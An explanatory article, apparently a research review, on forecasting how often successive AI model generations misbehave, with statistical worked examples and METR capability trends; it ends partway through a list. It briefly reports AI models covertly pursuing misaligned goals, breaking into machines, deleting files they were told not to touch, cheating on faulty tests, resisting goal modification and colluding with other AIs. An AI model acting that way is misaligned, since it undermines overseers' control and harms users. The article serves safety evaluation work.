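# Forecasting dangerous propensities from a handful of model generations

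## Capabilities, propensities and model generations

Forecasting dangerous propensities means estimating how often future AI models will deceive their overseers, get round restrictions or take other harmful actions that nobody asked for. Usually, a developer or an outside evaluator runs the same test on two or three successive releases and uses the change in the rate of misbehaviour to predict the rate for the next release.

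A *capability* is what a model can do when it is trying and its users have prompted it well. A *propensity* is how often a model does something in a given kind of situation when it could do otherwise. A model that can break into a test network when an evaluator tells it to has that capability. If the same model, asked only to back up some files, breaks into a neighbouring machine in 3 runs out of 100, its propensity to do so in that situation is 3%. A model can have a capability and never use it. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that has the knowledge to coach someone through making a bioweapon but declines. Evaluators can separate capability from propensity by varying the instructions. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) does this to distinguish agents that covertly pursue misaligned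 goals unprompted from agents that can do so when told to.

Developers need forecasts because they cannot test a model before it exists, and its safeguards take time to build. Monitoring software, access controls and protection against theft must be ready when the model is first used, which may be inside the company well before any public release. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, already includes some forecasting. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes online, developers of the most advanced models must define tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. They must define the tiers by capabilities and may add propensities. A developer can therefore meet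 the forecasting duty without forecasting any propensity, even though the Code elsewhere lists harmful resistance to goal modification and collusion with other AI systems as possible sources of risk.

### How developers make a model

A *training recipe* is everything that goes into making a model: the data, architecture, computing power ("compute"), and the methods and order of the training stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, training usually starts with *pretraining*, in which a neural network learns to predict very large amounts of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet an assistant.

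*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model makes attempts, people or automatic checks score them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification, so the rate of any tested behaviour in the released model partly reflects when the developer stopped.

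A *model generation* is one released model in a developer's sequence and counts as one data point in a trend, no matter how many questions evaluators ask it. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model partway through training, so a single training run can supply many. A *model family* is a set of models of different sizes that a developer built with nearly the same recipe. Models with the same brand name may not share a recipe, since developers sometimes make a small model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one.

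Much of the training recipe stays fixed across checkpoints of one model or members of one family, but it often changes between generations. OpenAI's step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is a well-documented example. The research group Epoch AI estimates that until recently most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason at length made extra post-training far more productive. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI responded by scaling up post-training on a smaller model. If GPT-5 had misbehaved more often than GPT-4.5 on some test, the cause could have been greater capability, heavier use of RL, different data, or the smaller network. Each of these is a *confound*, something else that changed along with the variable of interest and could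 explain the result. Recipe changes also produce *between-generation noise*, which is variation between releases that no trend explains and that adding test questions does not reduce.

### Why propensities are harder to extrapolate

Capability mostly rises with investment. Developers spend more to make their models more capable, and models trained with more compute have tended to perform better. Progress is uneven across tasks, but few developers try to make their next model worse at skills such as programming.

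Propensities can rise or fall from one model generation to the next. A developer that finds too much of a behaviour can train against it, but can also strengthen a behaviour by accident. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how reward signals can accidentally teach a model to cheat on a test, because the model is rewarded for winning and not for following the rules.

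The mathematics of measurement differs too. Test designers usually describe success on a task with a logistic curve, an S-shaped function written σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). If θ is a model's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the curve, then

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)).

More ability always helps. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this form does not suit propensities, where both too much and too little can cause failure. Take a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless model takes the long shot and an over-cautious one takes the $10. The researchers therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one,

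P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

where θ now stands for the propensity, b₁ and b₂ mark the ends of the acceptable band, and A scales the peak to 1. A developer aiming for such a band may push a propensity up in one generation and down in the next, and both moves can be improvements.

Propensities can still be measured. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prompted models from six families towards one extreme or the other of a trait, their estimates reflected the shift, and estimates from one set of questions predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back. Propensity and capability together predicted results better than either alone. The traits were mild, such as risk aversion, introversion and a preference for red over blue. The experiment also means that a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, can change a propensity without retraining,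 so a forecast has to specify the situation as well as the model.

The largest body of evidence on how situations affect models' propensities comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) analyses 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings, each of which gave the model a chance to act in ways people would disapprove of. The researchers varied 12 features of the settings independently. Stated goals, conflicts between the AI's goals and people's, explicit warnings against misaligned behaviour, and instructions about acting independently had the largest effects. In one setting, a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when the scenario contained no goal conflict. When there was a conflict, they often asked the user for clarification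 instead, which the researchers thought might have a benign explanation.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that adding irrelevant filler to a scenario raised the rate of disapproved behaviour in Anthropic's models, lowered it in Meta's, made almost no difference to Google's and had mixed effects on OpenAI's. They concluded that the effect varied more by developer than by capability. Extrapolating from a single trend line for all four companies would therefore have hidden these differences.

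Many tests describe a scenario in a paragraph and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers are a poor guide to what an agent does when it has real tools, a long stream of messages and files, and nobody pointing out the moral choice. Their argument is partly conceptual and they call their evidence preliminary, but it is a reason not to combine questionnaire results for an old model with agent results for a new one in a single trend.

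### When growing skill looks like growing inclination

Many harmful acts are difficult, so a model too weak to carry one out, or to notice the opportunity, will score low on a test for that behaviour whatever its inclination. This problem is called *capability-dependence*.

Suppose three successive models all try to get round a restriction in 20% of test runs, but the test counts only the attempts that work. If the models succeed in 5%, 50% and 90% of their attempts, the test gives rates of 1%, 10% and 18%. The measured rate rises eighteenfold even though the models are no more inclined to try. Counting failed attempts as well would only partly solve this, because a model that doesn't notice a way round the restriction won't try it.

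The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Tests for hallucination or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often compare a model's answer with a reference answer. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that further training may make a model worse at recalling facts, which raises its measured misalignment even if its disposition hasn't changed. The study therefore flags any retrained model whose capability score is more than 5 percentage points below the original model's. By the same logic, a new generation could look more honest only because it recalls more facts.

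Incidents outside the laboratory raise the same difficulty. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of publicly reported incidents, considers a coding agent that deletes files it was not supposed to touch. The agent may have been pursuing another objective, or it may have misunderstood its instructions. According to the study, the innocent explanation will probably become less plausible for some kinds of behaviour as models grow more competent. That seems right, but it complicates any count of such incidents over time, because the same deletion would get a different label in a later year.

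Romero-Alvarado and colleagues dealt with capability-dependence by writing questions easy enough that skill did not limit performance. Their method transfers well to risk aversion but badly to sabotage, because sabotage tasks can't be made easy without becoming unrealistic. The more general remedy is to measure capability separately from propensity and report both. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which tests models in a simulated criminal setting, adds a practical reason to do so: choosing a model because it scores lower on dangerous tasks does not change its propensity, and later training or better supporting software can turn that propensity into dangerous behavior.

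### Choosing the horizontal axis

Forecasters mostly plot propensities against release date, training compute or a measure of general capability, and this choice can reverse the direction of the trend.

The direction of a trend in misbehaviour can depend on whether models are ordered by date, capability or training compute. GPT-5 came out after GPT-4.5 and did better on many useful tasks, but Epoch AI judges that it very likely used less compute in its final training run. If some misbehaviour were rarer in GPT-5, its rate would fall with date and capability but rise with compute.

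Release dates are public, and a forecaster doesn't have to predict future dates. But models released on the same date can differ widely in capability. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 nano at 138.8 and GPT-5 mini at 142.0 on its capability scale, both under 7 August 2025, while the full GPT-5 from the same launch is at 150. Compute is closer to a cause of capability, but the figures are often missing for the models that matter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that data are limited for closed models, especially recent ones. It is also unclear what compute to count. If a large model writes training data for a small one, the small model's total could include or exclude the compute that went into the large one.

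The scale behind those scores is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). It merges 41 benchmarks into a single measure of general capability, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains, by comparing models that have taken overlapping sets of tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which is the logistic curve again:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its steepness. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them. The calculation uses only benchmark results, with no assumptions about date or compute, so a forecaster can plot the index against either one without circularity. The other common capability measure is the *time horizon*: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes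 with a stated probability, usually 50%.

A capability axis makes capability-dependence easier to see but does not remove it, because a general index may rise faster or slower than the particular skill a harmful act requires. A forecast for a given date then also requires predicting how capable the next model will be. In practice, a capability axis may rely partly on release dates. Järviniemi and colleagues sorted their models into four capability groups by time horizons measured by the evaluation organisation METR, but where METR had no figure they used release date and the capabilities of the developer's other models. They repeated the analysis with the ECI as a check. They still warn that comparisons of propensity between models are inconclusive, because the models differ simultaneously in capability, training and *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is probably being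 tested.

### Rates and log-odds

The vertical axis also needs a scale. Propensities are usually percentages, and a straight line through percentages soon runs below 0% or above 100%. Statisticians avoid this by converting each rate p into its *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which has no upper or lower limit. A rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99 and log-odds of about −4.6. A rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of about −2.2, and a rate of 50% has log-odds of 0.

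Equal steps on the log-odds scale multiply the odds by equal amounts. Järviniemi and colleagues note that moving from 1% to 2%, from 5% to 10%, from 33% to 50% or from 96% to 98% roughly doubles the odds each time, and they see it as a virtue that the scale treats these changes as about equal. For rare, dangerous behaviour, it usually is. A rise of 4 percentage points means five times as many incidents if the rate starts at 1%, but is hardly noticeable if it starts at 50%. However, a rate of zero has no finite log-odds, which is awkward because zero is a common result in this field. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no disapproved behaviour in the first versions of their settings, and had to redesign them to get some.

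Choosing a scale also means assuming something about how the rate will change. If one generation misbehaves in 1% of runs and the next in 10%, a straight line through the percentages predicts 19% for the third. A straight line through the log-odds multiplies the odds by 11 again and predicts 55%. A forecaster could put a *prediction interval* around either figure, meaning a range that should contain the next observation with a stated probability, but that probability is correct only if the fitted model is right. The three imaginary models that tried to get round a restriction in 20% of runs succeeded in 1%, 10% and 18% of runs. More skill could not have raised the rate above 20%, because the models did not try in the other runs.

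## What two, three or eight data points can show

A forecaster who plots log-odds against generation number usually assumes a straight line with some scatter around it:

y = α + βx + ε,

where y is the log-odds of the behaviour in generation x, β is the change in log-odds per generation, and ε is whatever the trend does not explain. The standard deviation of ε, written σ, is the typical distance between a generation's result and the line. Least squares, the usual fitting method, picks the α and β that minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line.

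How much a trend means depends mostly on σ. If σ is small, three rising points are good evidence of a real rise, but if it is large, they could easily be luck. Two generations give no information about σ, because a line passes exactly through any two points and the distances from it are zero even if the behaviour jumps about at random. Fitting the line uses up two pieces of information, one for its height and one for its slope, so n generations leave n − 2 *degrees of freedom* for estimating σ. Three generations leave one, and adding a second explanatory variable, such as training compute, would use that up too.

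A forecaster who knew σ could form a 95% interval by going 1.96 standard errors (the typical size of the estimate's error) either side of an estimate. Estimating σ from the same few points requires a larger multiplier, from Student's t distribution. The multiplier is 12.7 for three points, 4.3 for four and 2.4 for eight.

### A forecast from three generations

Suppose a test finds some misbehaviour in 2%, 5% and 9% of runs in three successive generations. The log-odds are −3.89, −2.94 and −2.31. With three equally spaced points, the least-squares slope is half the difference between the last value and the first:

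b = (−2.31 + 3.89)/2 = 0.79.

The odds therefore multiply by about 2.2 per generation. The average log-odds is −3.05, which is the line's value at generation 2. Two generations later the line reaches −3.05 + 2 × 0.79 = −1.47, so the forecast for generation 4 is 19%.

The next step is to estimate the scatter. The line passes through −3.84, −3.05 and −2.26, so the data miss it by −0.05, 0.11 and −0.05. The squares of the unrounded misses add up to 0.0167. Dividing by the single degree of freedom and taking the square root gives s = 0.129 as the estimate of σ. The standard error of a prediction for generation x₀ is

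s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ(x − x̄)²),

where x̄ is the average generation number. The 1 stands for the new generation's own scatter, 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. Here the result is 0.129 × √(1 + 1/3 + 4/2) = 0.236.

Multiplying by 12.7 gives a margin of 3.00, so the 95% prediction interval runs from −4.47 to 1.53 in log-odds, or from about 1% to 82%. A forecaster who wrongly used 1.96 instead of 12.7 would report 13% to 27%. On a chart, the three points would appear to fall almost exactly on a straight line. However, the 95% interval for the slope runs from −0.37 to 1.95, so the data are compatible with a falling trend.

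Even the width of the interval depends largely on chance. If the middle rate had been 4.3%, the three points would have fallen almost exactly on a line, and the interval around the forecast of 18% would have been less than 0.1 percentage points wide. If the middle rate had been 6%, the interval would have run from 0.03% to 99.5%. With 1,000 test runs per generation, a rate of 5% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so the same model could have produced either result. If the method's assumptions hold, its intervals contain the true value 95% of the time over many repetitions, but a single interval from three points gives little information. An estimate of σ from another source helps a great deal. If the forecaster knew that σ was 0.5, the interval in the original example would be 4% to 58%.

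### Sampling error and between-generation noise

The scatter around a trend combines between-generation noise with sampling error, which arises because a test observes a limited number of runs. If τ is the standard deviation of the between-generation noise and N is the number of independent test runs for each generation, then approximately

σ² = τ² + 1/(N × p(1 − p)).

Suppose the rate is 5% and τ is 0.5. Then σ is 0.68 with 100 runs per generation, 0.52 with 1,000 and 0.50 with 100,000. Increasing the runs from 100 to 1,000 is therefore worthwhile, but adding more after that barely reduces σ.

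The formula assumes independent runs, but repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes an agent that attempts 20 tasks 20 times each and succeeds 48% of the time. The standard error is 2.5 percentage points if the 400 attempts are treated as independent, and 7.3 if the calculation accounts for their being grouped into 20 tasks. More attempts at the same tasks would keep shrinking the first figure, but the second would still include the uncertainty from having tried only 20 tasks. Ignoring this grouping can produce spurious differences between models, according to *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*.

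More data of one kind reduces only the matching kind of error. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains that on leaderboards of AI agents, more tasks average out differences between tasks, and the same holds for benchmarks and for scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent). By the same reasoning, averaging out differences between model generations requires data from more generations.

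Evaluators can still compare generations more precisely by giving every generation the same questions. Some questions are harder or more tempting than others, and a paired comparison cancels much of that variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing can let evaluators detect differences several times smaller. Pairing does not remove any noise that came from training.

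### How much identical training runs differ

The cleanest way to measure training noise is to train the same recipe several times and change only the random seed, the number that sets chance details such as a network's starting values and the order of its data. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls this too expensive for large models and proposes a much cheaper method, measuring the scatter among the last few checkpoints of one run. Because those checkpoints share a starting point and most of their training history, this method may miss differences between runs.

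The largest public experiment of this kind in pretraining, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), covers fifty runs, ten at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with sudden spikes in training error and drops in performance. Models with similar overall scores often gave different answers to individual questions. Agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Measures of gender bias, the closest thing in the study to a propensity, varied a lot between seeds, though the researchers attributed this to unreliable bias tests.

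Results for capabilities are similar in larger models. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their starting values. The standard deviation of the copies' scores ranged from about 0.2 percentage points on a benchmark with 10,042 questions to about 2 points on one with 100. It was generally well below the sampling margin for the same benchmark.

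Post-training can be much less stable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration with three seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they abandoned five conclusions they had already written down. The share of answers that ignored the requested format was 10%, 41% and 3%. If the same models had been successive releases in the order 3%, 10% and 41%, many readers would have seen an alarming trend. Yet all three models reasoned in Greek equally reliably, so the noise in one behaviour is a poor guide to the noise in another.

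Safety test results also vary with the seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions and then gave them 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, changing only the seed changed the share of requests a model fulfilled from 73% to 82%. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, fine-tuned one model on several versions of the same training answers, using three seeds for each, and measured how often it answered ambiguous social questions whose correct answer was "unknown". One version raised that rate with every seed, by an average of 0.82 percentage points, and another lowered it with every seed, by an average of 1.53 points. A version meant to keep answers short but hedged gave highly unstable results across seeds.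 An estimate of noise from one recipe may therefore not apply to another.

The experiment closest to the behaviours that worry safety researchers is in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026). They used RL on coding problems with faulty tests, so that the model learned to cheat, and then measured wider misalignment as an average of ten scores between 0 and 1. Five runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. When they first trained the model on documents that presented such cheating as acceptable, four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55. The ranges don't overlap, so a few runs were enough to reveal a difference that large. Jose and Stastny also point out that error bars calculated from test samples can understate the variation between runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* covers 104 combinations of model and training data with one seed for each, so its error bars leave out most of the variation between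 training runs.

If Jose and Stastny's scores are treated as rates, the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe is roughly 0.2 to 0.4 log-odds. For the three format-failure rates from Kirouane and Petrocheilos, it is about 1.6. Successive releases also differ in their recipes, which should add noise, although a developer may remove some of it by testing several candidates and discarding the worst. A σ of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable working assumption, but it could be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction. A handful of repeat runs would not be enough to estimate σ precisely. For example, Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate a standard deviation of 4.4 points from their three scores, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

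The t multipliers assume that the noise follows a bell curve, and that may not hold either. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models on addition and tested them on longer sums than they had seen. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with models that had learned to generalise in one and models that mostly had not in the other. If one of a developer's models happened to fall in the low cluster and the next in the high one, the developer would see a sudden jump, even if the chance of landing in each cluster had barely changed.

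### How quickly more generations help

For n equally spaced generations, the standard error of the slope is

σ/√(n(n² − 1)/12).

The standard error is 0.71σ for three generations, 0.32σ for five and 0.15σ for eight. Doubling the number of generations cuts it by nearly two-thirds, because a longer series has more points and spreads them over a wider range. The table uses a σ of 0.5 and assumes that the estimate of σ from the data is also 0.5.

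| Generations | Degrees of freedom | t multiplier | Standard error of slope | 95% margin on slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12.7 | 0.35 | ±4.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.3 | 0.22 | ±0.96 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.2 | 0.16 | ±0.50 |
| 8 | 6 | 2.4 | 0.08 | ±0.19 |

With three generations, a margin of 4.5 means the data are consistent with the odds rising or falling by a factor of about 90 per generation. A true slope of 0.79, as in the worked example, would usually be distinguishable from zero with five generations, but often not with four. Eight generations would measure it well if the same straight line held throughout. That assumption gets weaker as the series gets longer, because a developer may change its training method several times over eight generations.

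Even a precise slope doesn't make the next release predictable. If the forecaster knew the line exactly and it gave 19% for the next generation, the 95% prediction interval with σ at 0.5 would still run from 8% to 38%, because individual models vary around the line. Long series are much better for establishing that a behaviour is rising than for predicting its rate in a particular model.

### Thirty behaviours and ten trends

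Evaluators usually test for more than one behaviour. Suppose they track 30 behaviours over three generations, and the scores differ only because of noise. Three different scores can occur in six orders, one rising steadily and one falling steadily, so noise alone produces a steady trend a third of the time. On average, about five of the 30 behaviours will appear to rise steadily and another five to fall steadily. If the behaviours vary independently, the chance that at least one appears to rise steadily is 99.6%.

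If an evaluator picks out the five rising behaviours for a report, all five rises may therefore be due to chance. With a fourth generation, the number of steady trends expected by chance among the 30 behaviours falls from ten to two or three. With a fifth, it falls to an average of one for every two such sets of tests.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 30 behaviours below 5%, each test must meet a threshold of 0.17%. With eight generations, this raises the t multiplier from 2.4 to about 5.4, and a strong trend can still pass, but with three generations it raises the multiplier from 12.7 to 382, and almost no trend can. A more useful precaution for a short series is to name the few behaviours of most concern before looking at the results, then check any surprising trend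 in the other behaviours against the next release.

Counting trends across many behaviours does not make up for having so few data points. If 15 of 30 behaviours rise steadily when five would be expected to by chance, something has probably changed, but it may be only one thing, since a single release that is unusually willing to take initiative could score higher on a dozen tests at once. When behaviours move together, the expected number of steady rises by chance is still five, but the actual number can be far above or below that.

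### When no test run shows the behaviour

The most dangerous behaviours often have a measured rate of zero. The *rule of three* gives an upper limit for the true rate. If an event does not occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Kirouane and Petrocheilos apply the rule to their original models, which reasoned in Greek in none of 1,000 cases, and get an upper limit of about 0.3%.

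A zero count can make it look as if there is a trend when there is none. Suppose one generation misbehaves in 0 of 300 runs and the next in 3 of 300. These results don't show that the rate changed, because the upper limit on the first model's rate is 1%, which is the rate observed in the second.

To put a zero on the log-odds scale, analysts often add half an event to both the number of runs with misbehavior and the number without. Under this method, 0 of 100 becomes log-odds of −5.3 and 0 of 10,000 becomes −9.9. If the next generation misbehaves in 1% of runs, its log-odds are −4.6, so the apparent rise is 0.7 in the first case and 5.3 in the second. Much of the larger rise comes from the adjustment. A logistic regression fitted directly to the counts doesn't need the adjustment, but it still can't determine how far below 3/n the true rate lies.

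The rule also needs independent trials. A thousand runs spread over 20 scenarios may give the evaluator little idea of what the model would do in a twenty-first. Like any estimate of sampling error, the limit applies only to the model tested, not to its successor.

### What a prior adds

A forecaster can supplement the data with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the slope chosen before seeing the results. Suppose a behaviour's measured rate rises from 2% to about 5% between two generations, an increase of 1.0 log-odds, and each result has a standard error of 0.5. The increase then has a standard error of 0.5 × √2 = 0.71, or a variance of 0.5. The forecaster, who thinks most behaviours change slowly and are as likely to fall as to rise, chooses a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, or a variance of 0.25, as the prior for the slope.

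Bayes' rule combines the two by weighting each according to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The data have a precision of 2 and the prior has a precision of 4, so the updated slope is

(2 × 1.0 + 4 × 0)/(2 + 4) = 0.33,

with a standard deviation of √(1/6) = 0.41. The estimate has moved two-thirds of the way back to zero, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. The forecaster now gives about a 79% probability that the trend is upward, and expects the odds to multiply by 1.4 in the next generation instead of 2.7.

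This makes a forecast from two generations possible, but the result depends mostly on the prior. The estimated slope would have been 0.11 if the forecaster had used a prior standard deviation of 0.25, and 0.67 with a standard deviation of 1.0. Two people could therefore reach very different forecasts from the same two releases without either making a mistake. Their disagreement shrinks as generations accumulate. With the original prior and the same noise, the data get a third of the weight after two generations, two-thirds after three, 91% after five and 98% after eight.

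Centring the prior on zero is reasonable for a behaviour that a developer might either strengthen by accident or train away. A positive centre makes more sense if the developer has just adopted a training method known to reward the behaviour. Shrinkage lowers the central estimate for every rising behaviour, including those that really are rising fast, so a developer deciding how soon to build a safeguard should look at the upper part of the distribution as well as its centre. Here the 95% interval for the slope runs from −0.47 to 1.13, so a rise as fast as the one observed remains quite possible.

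### Pooling across behaviours and developers

The forecaster can also learn from other behaviours and other companies. At one extreme, *complete pooling* fits a single line to everything. At the other, a forecaster fits each series separately. *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024) describes the weakness of each: separate fits can be unreliable for groups with little data, while a single fit generalises poorly. *Partial pooling* is a compromise. As *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling for Tailoring Metric Thresholds* (2018) explains for software projects, each group gets its own intercept and slope, but the model adjusts them towards the overall pattern. For behaviour j,

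y = αⱼ + βⱼx + ε, with βⱼ drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation ω.

The model estimates μ and ω from all the series together, so the data help to determine the prior. Suppose 30 behaviours have an average slope of 0.2, and their true slopes vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. If one behaviour has a slope of 0.79 over three generations, with noise of 0.5 in each generation's measurement, its pooled estimate would be 0.45 ± 0.23. This shrinkage also reduces the multiple-comparisons problem, because it pulls the most extreme slopes back toward the average, and those slopes are the most likely to be partly due to luck.

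Pooling can also supply the missing estimate of σ. Thirty behaviours with one degree of freedom each have 30 in total, which reduces the t multiplier from 12.7 to 2.04. This requires the behaviours to be equally noisy and to vary independently. They were not equally noisy in the three Greek-language models, whose format failures ranged from 3% to 41% while the language of their reasoning stayed the same. They also don't vary independently when a release shifts many of them at once.

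Safety researchers already use partial pooling within a single study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared success on five laboratory tasks between novices who had AI help and novices who had only the internet. The researchers fitted models with and without pooling across tasks and chose a pooled one because it better predicted results left out of the fit. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software that the UK AI Security Institute has released for this kind of analysis. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends explicit statistical models that separate the sources of variation. A forecaster with three model generations can hold out only one or two of them, so it is much harder to check whether pooling improves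 forecasts of future releases.

The forecaster has to assume *exchangeability*, meaning that before seeing the data, there is no reason to expect one series to behave differently from another. This is doubtful for behaviours. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that narrow fine-tuning raised deception fairly consistently across eight models, but the size and nature of other changes varied considerably. It concludes that this misalignment is better described as a pattern of separate changes than as one overall rate. Pooling measurements of deception across models therefore looks safer than pooling deception with other behaviours. The assumption is most dangerous for a behaviour that is an exception, because pooling will move its estimated slope towards those of the ordinary ones.

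Pooling across developers has similar problems, as the opposite effects of irrelevant filler on Anthropic's and Meta's models suggest. It also requires shared tests or shared models to connect the developers' results. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* warns that a hierarchical prior will produce estimates even for comparisons the data barely support, but cannot make up for a missing connection. Where the tests do match, the newest developers would gain the most precision, but their estimates would also depend most on the assumption that slopes are similar across developers. If true slopes varied between developers with a standard deviation of 0.3, the pooled slope for a developer with only two releases would give 15% of the weight to its own models and 85% to the average of its competitors.

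## Capability trend lines fitted to released models

General capability should be easier to extrapolate than a propensity. Developers consistently try to increase it, it has grown enormously since 2019, and evaluators have measured it in dozens of models from competing companies. Some forecasts are also old enough to check. The two best-documented fits are METR's trend in time horizons and a test for acceleration that Anthropic first published in April 2026.

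### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR tested 13 leading models on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds at most, and the longest take about 30 hours. The researchers based most of these durations on more than 800 timed attempts by skilled people.

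METR fits a separate logistic curve to each model's results. A March 2026 post by METR gives the formula:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and about a tenth of it if β is 0.6.

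METR then plots the logarithm of h against release date and fits a straight line. If the slope is b per month, the horizon doubles every (ln 2)/b months. For models from 2019 to early 2025, the doubling time was about seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. The extended line reaches one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Kwa and colleagues randomly perturbed their data 10,000 times to see how far that date would move. They also warned that the growth rate could change, and thought it might already have risen in 2024.

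### Which years to fit

In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks and published doubling times for three periods. The last two columns below are calculated from those doubling times. The projection starts from the estimated 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Projected horizon, November 2026 |
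|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 19 hours |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 37 hours |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17× | about 90 hours |

The fit starting in 2019 gave the same doubling time as METR's old tasks, but it averaged a slow early period with a fast recent one. The recent rate would matter more for a forecast one year ahead, but there are fewer models to estimate it from.

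For the fit from 2023, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time was 107 to 161 days, which gives a range of 26 to 57 hours around the projected 37. METR calculates such intervals by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing random samples from the data and refitting the curve. It resampled tasks and attempts but not models, so the range leaves out noise between model generations.

The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Largely as a result, the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two fits used mostly the same models.

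### Too few long tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. It found that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 12 hours could take a person four hours. The best models now pass so many of the tasks that few remain to show where their limits are. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it put a notice on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

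In this range, small statistical choices have large effects. METR had been using a penalty that made every model's curve slightly too shallow. Removing it in March 2026 cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. The METR post that explained the correction went on to test other choices on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon stood at about 12 hours:

- Counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success lowered the horizon to 9 hours. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, but without failures on easy tasks the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% sooner.
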